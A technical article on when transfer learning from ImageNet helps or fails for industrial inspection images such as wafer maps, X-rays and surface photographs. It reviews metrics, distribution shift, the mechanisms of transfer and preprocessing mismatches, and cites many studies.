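# Transfer learning from ImageNet to industrial inspection images: when it fails and how to detect it

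## Inspection images, pretrained networks and two kinds of shift

Transfer learning means training a model on one task and then using it as the starting point for another. In factory inspection, the first task is usually classifying ImageNet, a labelled collection of over a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The second is deciding from an image whether a part is good, or which defect it has. Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* that this approach remains widely used because it is practical when labelled defects are scarce.

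Transfer learning from ImageNet to inspection images can fail in two ways. The inspection images may look so little like photographs that pretraining on ImageNet doesn't help, or makes the results worse. Or the system may work well in development and then fail in production because the images on the line have changed.

### What inspection images look like

The wafer map is the inspection image least like a photograph, because it is made from test results, without a camera. A chip factory tests every chip on a round silicon wafer and records the results in a grid: 0 where there is no chip, 1 for a chip that passed, and 2 for one that failed. The pattern of failures can help identify the process step that caused them. According to *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (2026), a ring with an open middle suggests residue from cleaning off the photoresist (the light-sensitive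 coating), while failures along the whole rim suggest a temperature fault. In *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, a study of a public wafer-map collection, Tolani (2026) replaced each number with two yes/no channels, chip present and chip failed, because a network might otherwise treat a 2 as twice a 1.

Scanning electron microscopes produce greyscale close-ups of single defects at nanometre scale. Huang, Sieg and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 7,400 such images, covering 11 defect types, from IBM's fab in Albany for *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*. They cropped out annotations that would have affected training.

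X-ray images show the inside of a part. *InsightX Agent* (2025) lists voids, cracks and inclusions as the typical defects in castings and welds, none of them visible from the surface. *CXR-AD* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses X-ray images of chip packages to find internal bubbles, reports low contrast, heavy noise, and defects that are hard to separate from the part's own internal structure. A scanning acoustic microscope also looks inside a part, using focused sound. In the acoustic images of solder joints used in *Masked Autoencoder Self Pre-Training for Defect Detection in Microelectronics* (Röhrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), each joint is a single-channel picture of 64 by 64 pixels, where small circles are voids and bright irregular streaks are cracks.

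The remaining inspection images are ordinary grey or colour photographs of surfaces such as steel strip, carpet and printed plastic. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection*, list scratches, stains and uneven colour as the defects that colour cameras suit. Surface photographs are the inspection images most similar to ImageNet's, but they still differ. Objects in everyday photographs usually stand out, whereas a tiny flaw or an early crack may differ only slightly from the normal surface around it (*Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, 2026).

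### Why labelled defects are scarce

Defects are rare in well-run factories. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) cites a Bosch production line with 1,183,747 records and a defect rate of 0.6%, or roughly 7,000 defects, which is an unusually large number. Defects are hardest to collect at the end of the line, where a final inspection system usually sits, because earlier checks have already removed most of the bad parts. Some tests also destroy the part. Engineers can damage parts on purpose to get more examples, but artificial defects don't always match natural ones.

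Someone then has to label what is found. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) estimates that the manual work for a carpet line takes many months. Bai and colleagues outlined each X-ray defect by hand, and had to readjust the outline five to eight times per sample when the defects were small and dense. The solder joints could not be labelled from the image alone. Their labels came from a separate heat-flow measurement, and an LED counted as defective once that measurement had worsened by more than 20%.

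The resulting datasets are small and imbalanced. Huang and colleagues had 1,230 images of their most common defect type and 118 of their rarest. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) uses an even smaller dataset of Philips shaver parts, with 10 real training images each for smudges and fingerprints and 15 for interrupted print. Its test set has 8 images per class, so one misclassified image changes a class's detection rate by 12.5 percentage points.

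### Scores, and why accuracy misleads

An inspection model can pass a defective part, which is called an escape, or reject a good one, which is called a false reject. How much harm each mistake does depends on the product. Wheat and colleagues contrast food carrying dangerous bacteria, which can put a customer in hospital if it escapes, with a paint bubble that is only annoying. False rejects cause waste and downtime, and operators who see too many of them stop trusting the system.

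Let TP be the defective parts that the model refuses, FN the escapes, FP the false rejects and TN the good parts that it passes. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) counts these per component, which is what matters to a factory when several camera views show the same part. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false reject rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}.$$

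On a line with the Bosch defect rate, a model that passes everything has an accuracy of 99.4% and a recall of zero. Wafer maps have the same problem. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes, with about 85% of them in the class "None", meaning no defect pattern. A model that always predicts "None" has an accuracy of about 0.85 but a macro-F1 of about 0.10. The paper uses macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls of all classes, instead of accuracy.

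The scores that recur in this literature are these:

- Accuracy is the share of all images that get the right answer.
- Macro-F1 starts from F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), computed for each class in turn, and takes the plain average, so a class of 100 images weighs as much as a class of 100,000.
- mIoU (mean intersection over union) is for models that mark defective pixels. It is the area where the marked and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes.
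- mAP (mean average precision) is for models that draw boxes around defects. For each class it summarises, over all confidence thresholds, how many boxes are right and how many defects have a box, and then averages over classes. In the variant mAP@50 a box is right if its overlap with the true box, measured as above, is at least 0.5.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn defective part gets a higher defect score than a randomly drawn good one. Guessing gives 0.5.

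The choice between accuracy and macro-F1 matters even when no class dominates as heavily as "None" does. Tolani dropped the pattern-free maps and classified only the eight defect types. The same predictions had an accuracy of 0.895 and a macro-F1 of 0.856. The difference came from weak classes such as scratches, where F1 was only 0.70.

### Three ways to train a network

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across its input and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. The numbers in the filters are called weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on labelled images. Early layers tend to respond to edges, while later layers use the output of earlier ones and tend to respond to textures and shapes.

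Tolani's network takes a wafer map of 160 by 160 pixels and passes it through four blocks of two layers each. Each block halves the width and height, while the number of filters rises from 16 to 128 over the four blocks. The output is a 10 by 10 grid with 128 numbers at each position, or 12,800 in all. These numbers are the features, and the part of the network that produces them is the backbone. The head is the small final part that turns features into a decision, here with one output for each of the eight defect classes. Several inspection studies instead use vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another, but these networks are also divided into a backbone and a head.

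Training from scratch starts with random weights throughout the network, as Tolani did. Both forms of transfer start with a backbone already trained on ImageNet. The engineer replaces the old head, whose 1,000 outputs stand for ImageNet's classes, with a new one that has random weights and one output per inspection class. Training then changes only the head if the backbone is frozen, while fine-tuning also changes some or all of the backbone, normally in small steps to preserve what it has learned. The *Fine-Tuning* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses steps ten times larger for the new head than for the backbone.

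ResNet-18, a common backbone, outputs 512 features, so a new head with two outputs has 1,026 weights to fit, compared with about 11 million in the backbone. A head this small is hard to overfit badly, but if the frozen features miss what distinguishes a crack from a scratch, training the head cannot fix that. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Deep Learning Optimization and Computer Vision* recommend, as a rule of thumb, training only a new head when there is very little data, fine-tuning with a moderate amount, and either fine-tuning or training from scratch with a very large dataset.

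### Transfer gain and negative transfer

How much the ImageNet start is worth depends on the number of training images, $n$. Write

$$G(n) = \text{score(pretrained, } n \text{ images)} - \text{score(from scratch, } n \text{ images)}$$

for the transfer gain, where both terms use the same network design, the same training images and the same test set. Negative transfer means $G(n) < 0$: the pretrained start does worse than no pretraining.

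Dive into Deep Learning gives a real but non-industrial example. With 2,000 training images, half of hot dogs and half of other food, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 0.919 and the same network trained from scratch reached 0.843, so $G(2000) = 0.076$. The book repeats the exercise in three other software frameworks, with somewhat different networks and settings, and the gain ranges from 0.090 to 0.155. So $G$ depends on the whole training recipe as much as on the dataset. These figures also overstate the benefit of transfer, because hot dogs are one of ImageNet's classes and the from-scratch networks trained for only five or six passes through the data.

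The table below is invented, but its shape is typical.

| Training images | From scratch | Fine-tuned | G, fine-tuned | Frozen backbone | G, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 | 0.78 | +0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 | +0.09 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.84 | −0.10 |

Starting from pretrained weights helps a lot with 100 images, but fine-tuning gains nothing with 10,000, because by then the network can learn from the inspection images what it would have gained from ImageNet. The gain from the frozen backbone becomes negative because its features stay fixed while the network trained from scratch keeps learning. Fine-tuning reaches 0.80 with 100 images, 900 fewer labelled images than training from scratch needs, and for a factory this reduction is often more useful to know than the gain at a given number of images.

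*Multifaceted Analysis of Fine-Tuning in Deep Model for Visual Recognition* (2019) varied the training set between 30 and 1,200 images per class and found that the advantage of fine-tuning over training from scratch fell as images were added. Because the advantage can change with training set size $n$, *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) recommends plotting test error against $n$ rather than comparing two models at a single size, which can hide the point where their error curves cross.

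Measuring small gains and losses also requires repeated runs. When Tolani trained the same network from three random starts, macro-F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.01. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a $G$ of −0.01 from one run of each model is no evidence of negative transfer.

### Domain gap and deployment shift

The domain gap is the difference between the pretraining images and the inspection images. It exists from the start of a project, when both sets of images are already available, and an engineer can assess its effect by measuring $G(n)$. One remedy is in-domain pretraining on unlabelled images of the same kind as the inspection images. Röhrich and colleagues, for instance, hid 75% of each acoustic image and trained a network to fill in the rest.

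The deployment shift is the difference between the images used to develop and test a model and the images it processes on the line. It can appear months later without notice. $G(n)$ cannot detect it, because both scores in $G(n)$ come from development images. The domain gap and the deployment shift can each occur alone. A wafer-map network trained from scratch has no domain gap, but it may fail when the factory starts a product with a different chip layout. An X-ray system that began from ImageNet has a wide domain gap, but it may run for years on a stable machine without any deployment shift.

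DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide that accompanies a software library for checking image data, classifies deployment shift by what has changed. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ its correct label, and $P_{dev}$ and $P_{line}$ the distributions in development and on the production line.

In covariate shift, the input distribution changes, so $P_{line}(X) \neq P_{dev}(X)$, but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the images get darker as the lamp above the conveyor ages. A scratch still has the same label, but the network has to recognise it in images unlike those it was trained on.

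Label shift is a change in the defect mix: $P_{line}(Y) \neq P_{dev}(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$, the look of each class, stays the same. It can happen when a worn roller triples the number of scratches, or when engineers fill half the development set with defects to have enough to learn from. Label shift leaves recall, false reject rate and AUROC unchanged, but it can greatly change the share of rejected parts that are defective. If a model has a recall of 95% and a false reject rate of 2%, it rejects 970 parts from a test set of 1,000 defective and 1,000 good ones, and 98% of those rejected are defective. On a line with 0.6% defects, 10,000 parts include 60 defective ones. The model catches 57 of them but also rejects about 199 good parts, so only 22% of the parts it rejects are defective.

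Concept shift occurs when the correct labels change but the images do not, so that $P_{line}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{dev}(Y \mid X)$. For example, if a customer who used to accept scratches up to 2 mm now accepts only 1 mm, an image of a 1.5 mm scratch that was correctly labeled "good" last week should now be labeled "defective". Comparing new images with old ones cannot reveal this change. Detecting it requires new labels or notice from the quality department that the standard has changed.

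Real changes tend to mix the three. A new steel supplier may bring a different surface texture and different defects, and the plant may rewrite its tolerances at the same time. A shift can also affect too few parts to show in a batch. DataEval therefore separates drift detection, which compares a whole batch with the development images, from out-of-distribution detection, which scores one image at a time. A batch of a thousand parts can look normal as a whole and still include three parts of a type the line has never made.

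## What a network keeps from ImageNet after fine-tuning

The transfer gain measures how much pretraining helps, but not why. The reason matters for inspection because only some of the possible benefits depend on the new images resembling photographs. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

The oldest explanation for why pretraining helps is feature reuse. Filters that respond to edges, textures and shapes in photographs may also detect useful patterns in an X-ray or a wafer map, so the network doesn't have to learn them again from a few hundred images.

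Training on ImageNet leaves every layer with weights of a workable size, regardless of what its filters look like. A deep network multiplies its input by one layer of weights after another, so if the weights are a little too large or too small, the signal explodes or fades on its way through, and training slows down or fails.

The remaining explanation is that a pretrained network may start in a wide, flat basin of the loss landscape. Each position in this landscape is one setting of all the weights, and the height is the loss at that setting, the error that training reduces. In such a basin, training easily reaches a good solution and small changes to the weights do little harm.

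### Copying layers from one network to another

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured feature reuse layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first $n$ layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, randomly initialized the remaining layers and trained them on B.

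If the new network is less accurate than one trained entirely on B, the copied features may be too specific to A, or the new upper layers may not fit together with the frozen lower ones. To separate these causes, the team ran a control that copied layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B. The control's copied features were learned on B, so any drop in its accuracy comes from the poor fit between layers.

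Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying up to layer 3, 4 or 5 lowered accuracy, and most of the drop also appeared in the control, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training and the new layers could not recover that arrangement. At layers 6 and 7 the control was nearly back to normal, so most of the remaining loss came from features specific to A.

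A second split put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. With all the transferable layers frozen, accuracy was 25 points below the baseline, compared with 8 points for the random split. Untrained filters did worse still, and freezing three or more layers of them left accuracy close to chance. Features from a distant task are therefore better than untrained ones. But both halves of this split are photographs, and the gap between photographs and X-rays is surely wider.

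Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the drop. The fine-tuned networks beat the one trained on B alone by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when they kept at least five copied layers. Extra training time explains little of this gain, because the control had the same extra time and gained almost nothing. The benefit of training on A therefore lasted through 450,000 further training steps.

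### Training from scratch for longer

Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining comes from stopping the from-scratch network too early. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with boxes drawn around the objects. They trained a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone and changed the usual recipe only by training for longer and replacing the normalisation layers, which work badly when the images are so large that only two fit on each processor.

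After 180,000 training steps, the from-scratch detector had a mAP of 36.8 (out of 100, averaged over several overlap thresholds), and the pretrained one had 40.3. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1. The longer schedule is fairer than it looks, because ImageNet pretraining itself goes through 1.28 million images about a hundred times. When a detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 0.75, the from-scratch networks were ahead by 0.8 to 1.0 points. ImageNet's labels name an object without locating it, so pretraining helps little with exact position.

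The result held with surprisingly few images, and then it broke down:

| COCO training images | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 1,000 images, the from-scratch network reached the same training loss as the pretrained one but did far worse on new images. Tuning its settings separately raised its score only to 5.4. Because the training losses matched, faster optimisation can't explain the gap. The pretrained start must have led to a solution that generalises better, which points to feature reuse or the basin.

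On PASCAL VOC, an older detection set with 15,000 training images, the from-scratch detector never caught up with the pre-trained one (77.6 against 82.7). Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that the number of labelled objects matters as well as the number of images. VOC has about 2.3 objects per image and COCO about 7, so 15,000 VOC images hold roughly 35,000 objects and 10,000 COCO images roughly 70,000. If they are right, a factory with one defect per image has much less data than its image count suggests.

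### Medical images and the scale of the weights

Medical images resemble inspection images more than COCO images do, because the sign of disease is often a small local change in an otherwise normal picture. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) used about 250,000 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease and 223,000 chest X-rays.

On the retina images, ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.964 when trained from scratch and 0.967 with ImageNet weights. A plain network with 1.1 million weights, compared with ResNet-50's 23.6 million, scored 0.958 with or without pretraining, although it is far worse at classifying ImageNet. On the chest X-rays, pretraining lowered ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.844 for one condition and raised it from 0.883 to 0.889 for another. Both changes are about the size of the differences between repeated runs.

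With only 5,000 retina images, pretraining helped more, but mainly for the large network. ResNet-50's score rose from 0.922 to 0.946, while that of a network a third of its size rose from 0.936 to 0.939. Part of the gain therefore comes from offsetting the harm of using too large a network for the data. A smaller network still doesn't replace pretraining, since the pretrained ResNet-50 had the best score.

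Raghu and colleagues then isolated the effect of weight scaling by drawing random weights for each layer from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that layer's pretrained weights. This preserves the scale of the weights but not the pretrained filters.

| Retina images | Random start | Scale only | Full ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
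| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.960 |

With 10,000 images, the scale alone provided about three quarters of the gain. With 100,000 there was hardly any gain left to explain.

The features that did help were in the lowest layers. When the team copied pretrained weights into only part of ResNet-50, the first layer gave the largest single increase in training speed. They got the same speedup without ImageNet by filling the first layer with grey Gabor filters, which are striped patterns computed from a short formula. These filters resemble the edge detectors that networks learn in their first layer. The team also matched full transfer in both training speed and score by keeping the pretrained lower half and randomly initialising the rest with half as many channels.

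### Shuffled images and the basin

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested feature reuse by damaging the images. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. Then they cut every image into square blocks, shuffled the blocks, and repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller blocks. Shuffling blocks of one pixel destroys all edges and shapes and preserves only the overall distribution of pixel values.

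On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as feature reuse predicts. On the line drawings it didn't shrink, so something other than visual features was helping there. The pretrained network learned at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while the from-scratch network slowed drastically as the blocks got smaller. The speed benefit therefore doesn't depend on recognisable features, which agrees with the scale-only result in *Transfusion*.

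To look for a basin, Neyshabur and colleagues took two trained networks with weights $\Theta$ and $\Theta'$ and tested the networks on the straight line between them:

$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta + \lambda\,\Theta', \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

One way to compare two trained networks is to measure accuracy along the straight line between their weights. Accuracy stays high along the whole line if both networks lie in the same basin of the loss landscape, and collapses in the middle if a region of high loss separates them. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights generally showed no collapse, and some points between them performed slightly better than either network. Two networks trained from scratch showed a clear collapse, even when they started from identical random weights and differed only in the course of training.

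The weights of fine-tuned networks also stay close together. On photographs, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 193, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the contrast was much weaker, 200 compared with 255. Two fine-tuned networks also tended to get the same images wrong, while a fine-tuned and a from-scratch network disagreed more often. These results don't prove that the basin improves accuracy, since a shared starting point would keep two networks close together anyway.

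Neyshabur and colleagues saved a network at many stages of ImageNet pretraining and fine-tuned from each. Networks saved after about the tenth stage trained no faster than those saved at that point. Final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept rising until about the sixtieth stage, but on line drawings it levelled off at the tenth. A little pretraining is enough to speed up fine-tuning, but longer pretraining improves accuracy only when the new images resemble photographs.

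### Which mechanism matters when

*Transfusion* and the shuffled-block study seem to disagree about how much pretrained features matter. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, resolved much of this disagreement by varying dataset size, distance from ImageNet and network type together. They repeated the three initializations from *Transfusion* (random, scale only and full weights) on five medical datasets, with five runs of each. The results below are for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

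| Dataset | Network | Random | Scale only | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs, 3,662 | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Skin photographs, 25,331 | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays, 224,316 | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Tissue slides, 327,680 | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
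| | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

(The scores are agreement with graders for the retina set, recall for skin, and AUROC for the other two, so they compare only within a row.)

On the small retina set, ResNet-50 gained almost nothing from the scale of the pretrained weights alone and 0.043 from the full weights. It gained very little on the two large sets, which are also the furthest from ImageNet, and scale could account for most of its gain on the tissue slides. *Transfusion* had studied only large sets of this kind and subsets of them. On the skin photographs, the set nearest to ImageNet, the gains were large and required the pretrained features themselves.

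DeiT-S gained from the full weights on every dataset, and scaling explained little or none of the gain. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from data, and even 200,000 medical images were apparently too few.

Results still conflict somewhat for mid-sized datasets. Matsoukas and colleagues found that scaling accounted for 0.014 of ResNet-50's total gain of 0.038 on 10,239 mammography images, or a little over a third. Raghu and colleagues had found that it accounted for about three quarters of the gain on 10,000 retina images. They fixed their training settings in advance, while Matsoukas and colleagues searched for suitable learning rates. Well-scaled initial weights may matter more when the training settings have not been tuned, though the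 two studies also used different images and image sizes.

### Does a better ImageNet score mean better transfer?

Engineers often choose a backbone by its ImageNet accuracy. This would be sensible if transfer worked mainly through feature reuse and ImageNet features were general. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested the practice with 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets of everyday images such as food, pets, cars and aircraft. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 with a frozen backbone, 0.96 with fine-tuning and 0.55 when the networks were trained from scratch.

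The 0.99 correlation is for networks that Kornblith and colleagues retrained on ImageNet with the same settings. With publicly available weights, the kind a factory would download, the frozen-backbone correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some training tricks that barely change ImageNet accuracy made the frozen features much worse, including label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly uncertain answers. Choosing these settings badly reduced accuracy about as much as choosing the worst of the 16 networks instead of the best. Most of this difference disappeared after fine-tuning.

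The same study found that pretraining adds little when the new classes are finer than ImageNet's. ImageNet has ten broad classes of car, while the Stanford Cars dataset has 196 makes and models. Inception v4 reached 93.3% accuracy on Stanford Cars with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. On an aircraft dataset, training from scratch matched fine-tuning at 1,600 images, far below the threshold He and colleagues found for detection. Fine-tuning was still about 17 times faster on average across the datasets.

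Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, pointed out that all 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, as ImageNet did. They chose six other datasets collected for practical purposes: camera-trap photos of animals, retinas, proteins under a microscope, skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each, with extensive tuning. Among networks above 70% ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and task accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Ten more points of ImageNet accuracy were associated with a gain of half a point or less on four of the six datasets, about one point on the camera-trap photos and about three on the protein images.

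The earlier study found a stronger correlation partly because it averaged over 12 datasets, which smooths out noise that remains in a single one. But the kind of dataset also matters, because Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation again when they applied their own procedure to one of the earlier datasets (CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes). They also ruled out the number of classes, the size of the training set and the size of the network as explanations.

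Saturation partly explains the lack of improvement only for the satellite images, where every network above 60% ImageNet accuracy scored over 98.5%. The retina score still had room to improve, since stronger image augmentation (random changes of colour and geometry during training) raised it by 0.03 when better architectures didn't. Visual similarity to ImageNet was also a poor predictor of whether better ImageNet networks would help. They hardly helped on the cassava leaves, which are ordinary photographs, but did help on the protein images, which look nothing like ImageNet.

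### Newer backbones

Among recent networks, ImageNet accuracy is again only weakly related to performance on other kinds of images. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 pretrained models with frozen backbones on nine ecology tasks, ranging from drone video to plankton microscopy. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' average scores. The rank correlation was 0.55 over all models and 0.42 among those with ImageNet accuracy above 75%. The 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.15 to 0.65, so the drop is uncertain. The low overall correlation is more certain, but results from frozen features understate what fine-tuning could recover.

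However, there is evidence that learning algorithms that do better on ImageNet also do better when trained on another large dataset. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes work by Salaudeen and Hardt, who took six algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet and trained them on ImageNot, an alternative image collection. The gains were similar. But when a factory fine-tunes downloaded weights on 500 images, how those weights were trained matters as well as the algorithm.

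Two cell-imaging studies support that point with newer networks. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a convolutional EfficientNet-B5 scored 88% and a vision transformer scored 87.8% when both were trained from scratch. The large advantage that earlier work had reported for convolutional networks disappeared under controlled conditions. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026) reports that ImageNet weights helped most on tasks where cell shape matters. ResNet-50 did well with few labels, while the newer ConvNeXtV2-T improved more as labels were added. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) treats each design and its downloaded weights as a single unit for this reason, and cites a comparison of many models in which no backbone was best for every task.

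Small studies of greyscale images have found mixed results from ImageNet pretraining. *OCT Data is All You Need* (2025) trained a vision transformer on about 400 cross-sectional scans of the retina and got 60.4% accuracy from scratch against 57.4% with pretraining, although the pretrained network learned faster at first. Matsoukas and colleagues found the opposite for transformers, and a three-point difference in one small experiment doesn't outweigh their repeated runs. *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025) found that ImageNet weights helped large and some medium-sized backbones, but the benefit faded in the smallest ones, whose limited capacity restricted their performance however they were initialised. In the industrial comparison by Gharbage and colleagues, the newer ConvNeXt beat ResNet-50 once both were fully fine-tuned, and ConvNeXt's ImageNet weights were the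 best choice on X-rays but not on colour photographs.

### What to expect on a narrow, greyscale inspection set

If fine-tuned networks reuse ImageNet features, a small set of up to a few thousand images should gain from ImageNet with any common backbone, and a vision transformer should gain most. Colour filters have nothing to respond to in a grey image, but the edge filters should still work, as the computed grey filters in *Transfusion* did. It is less certain how far up the network the reuse extends. With 47 to 800 photographs in total, Kornblith and colleagues found that a frozen backbone did as well as fine-tuning or better. Results from the man-made and natural split suggest that freezing the upper layers will reduce accuracy more on images as unlike ImageNet as acoustic scans, so fine-tuning at least those layers is worth testing even with little data. With 100,000 images or more,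 a convolutional network should gain almost nothing in final score, while a transformer may still gain several points.

If pretraining helps by setting the scale of the weights, it should speed up training on a dataset of any size, however little the images resemble photographs. Any gain in the final score should shrink with longer training or more data. A factory that compares pretrained and random initialization on a short training schedule will therefore overestimate what ImageNet contributes.

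If fine-tuned networks end up in one basin, repeated runs from the same weights should agree, including on the defects they miss. Averaging five of them would then recover fewer missed defects than averaging five independent networks, and adding a from-scratch network may help more than adding a sixth fine-tuned one. Neyshabur and colleagues saw this agreement on X-rays as well as photographs, but none of these studies measured how it changes with the size of the training set.

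None of the datasets is as narrow as a single part under a fixed camera, so these predictions need checking on the factory's own images. A simple test is to train the same network from random weights, from scale-only weights and from the full ImageNet weights, using the same images and a long schedule, with several runs of each. If the scale-only network matches the full one, ImageNet's features give no measurable benefit on that task, and a smaller network trained from scratch may do just as well.

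## How inspection images clash with a network built for photographs

A downloaded backbone comes with fixed steps for preparing images. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the software library PyTorch resizes each image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels and scales the values to between 0 and 1. It then subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation: 0.485 and 0.229 for red, 0.456 and 0.224 for green, 0.406 and 0.225 for blue. According to PyTorch's documentation, the wrong preprocessing can lower accuracy or give incorrect outputs. But these steps are designed for photographs, and almost every one is a poor fit for a wafer map of 52 by 52 positions.

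### Grey levels and colour channels

Suppose the factory has saved the map as a grey image, with 0 for no chip, 127 for a pass and 255 for a fail. The usual way to feed a grey image to a three-channel network is to copy it into all three channels. After PyTorch's scaling the values are:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chip (0) | −2.12 | −2.04 | −1.80 |
| Pass (127) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
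| Fail (255) | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.64 |

In every channel, "pass" is about midway between "no chip" and "fail", an order that makes sense for brightness but is meaningless on a wafer map. The first layer's filters compute weighted sums of these values, so the step from empty background to a good chip (2.17 in red) has about the same effect as the step from a good chip to a failed one (2.19). The harmless outline of the wafer therefore produces about as strong an edge as a real defect. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026) uses this kind of coding, multiplying the codes 0, 1 and 2 by 127. A network can learn to work around the false order during fine-tuning, but not if its backbone is frozen.

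One-hot coding removes the order among categories by giving each its own yes/no channel. *Efficient Patch-Based Anomaly Detection Fused with Diffusion Driven Generative Modeling* (2026) turns 52 by 52 maps into three such channels. These fit the shape of a pretrained first layer, but they don't match what its filters learned from photographs. In photographs, the red, green and blue values mostly rise and fall together, whereas in a one-hot map exactly one channel is on at each position, and which category gets "red" is arbitrary. The two channels that Tolani used don't fit a three-channel layer.

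An engineer can replace the first layer with a randomly initialised one, but that discards the edge filters, which transfer best. WaferGuard's software documentation, *Wafer Map Defect Classification*, instead describes putting a small trainable layer in front of the frozen backbone. The layer computes three weighted sums of the input channels at each pixel, so training in effect picks a colour for each category. It has fewer than 20 weights, but training them requires backpropagating through the whole backbone. The added layer wasn't enough in that project, where the F1 for local defects at the wafer's edge was 0.75, compared with 0.99 for a small network trained from scratch.

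X-rays and electron microscope images are different, because their grey levels do have a real order. What they lose is the use of the colour filters. If a filter has weights $w_R$, $w_G$ and $w_B$ and all three channels hold the same grey image $g$, the response is

$$w_R * g + w_G * g + w_B * g = (w_R + w_G + w_B) * g,$$

where $*$ means sliding the filter over the image. A filter for red against green has weights that nearly cancel, so it responds to almost nothing.

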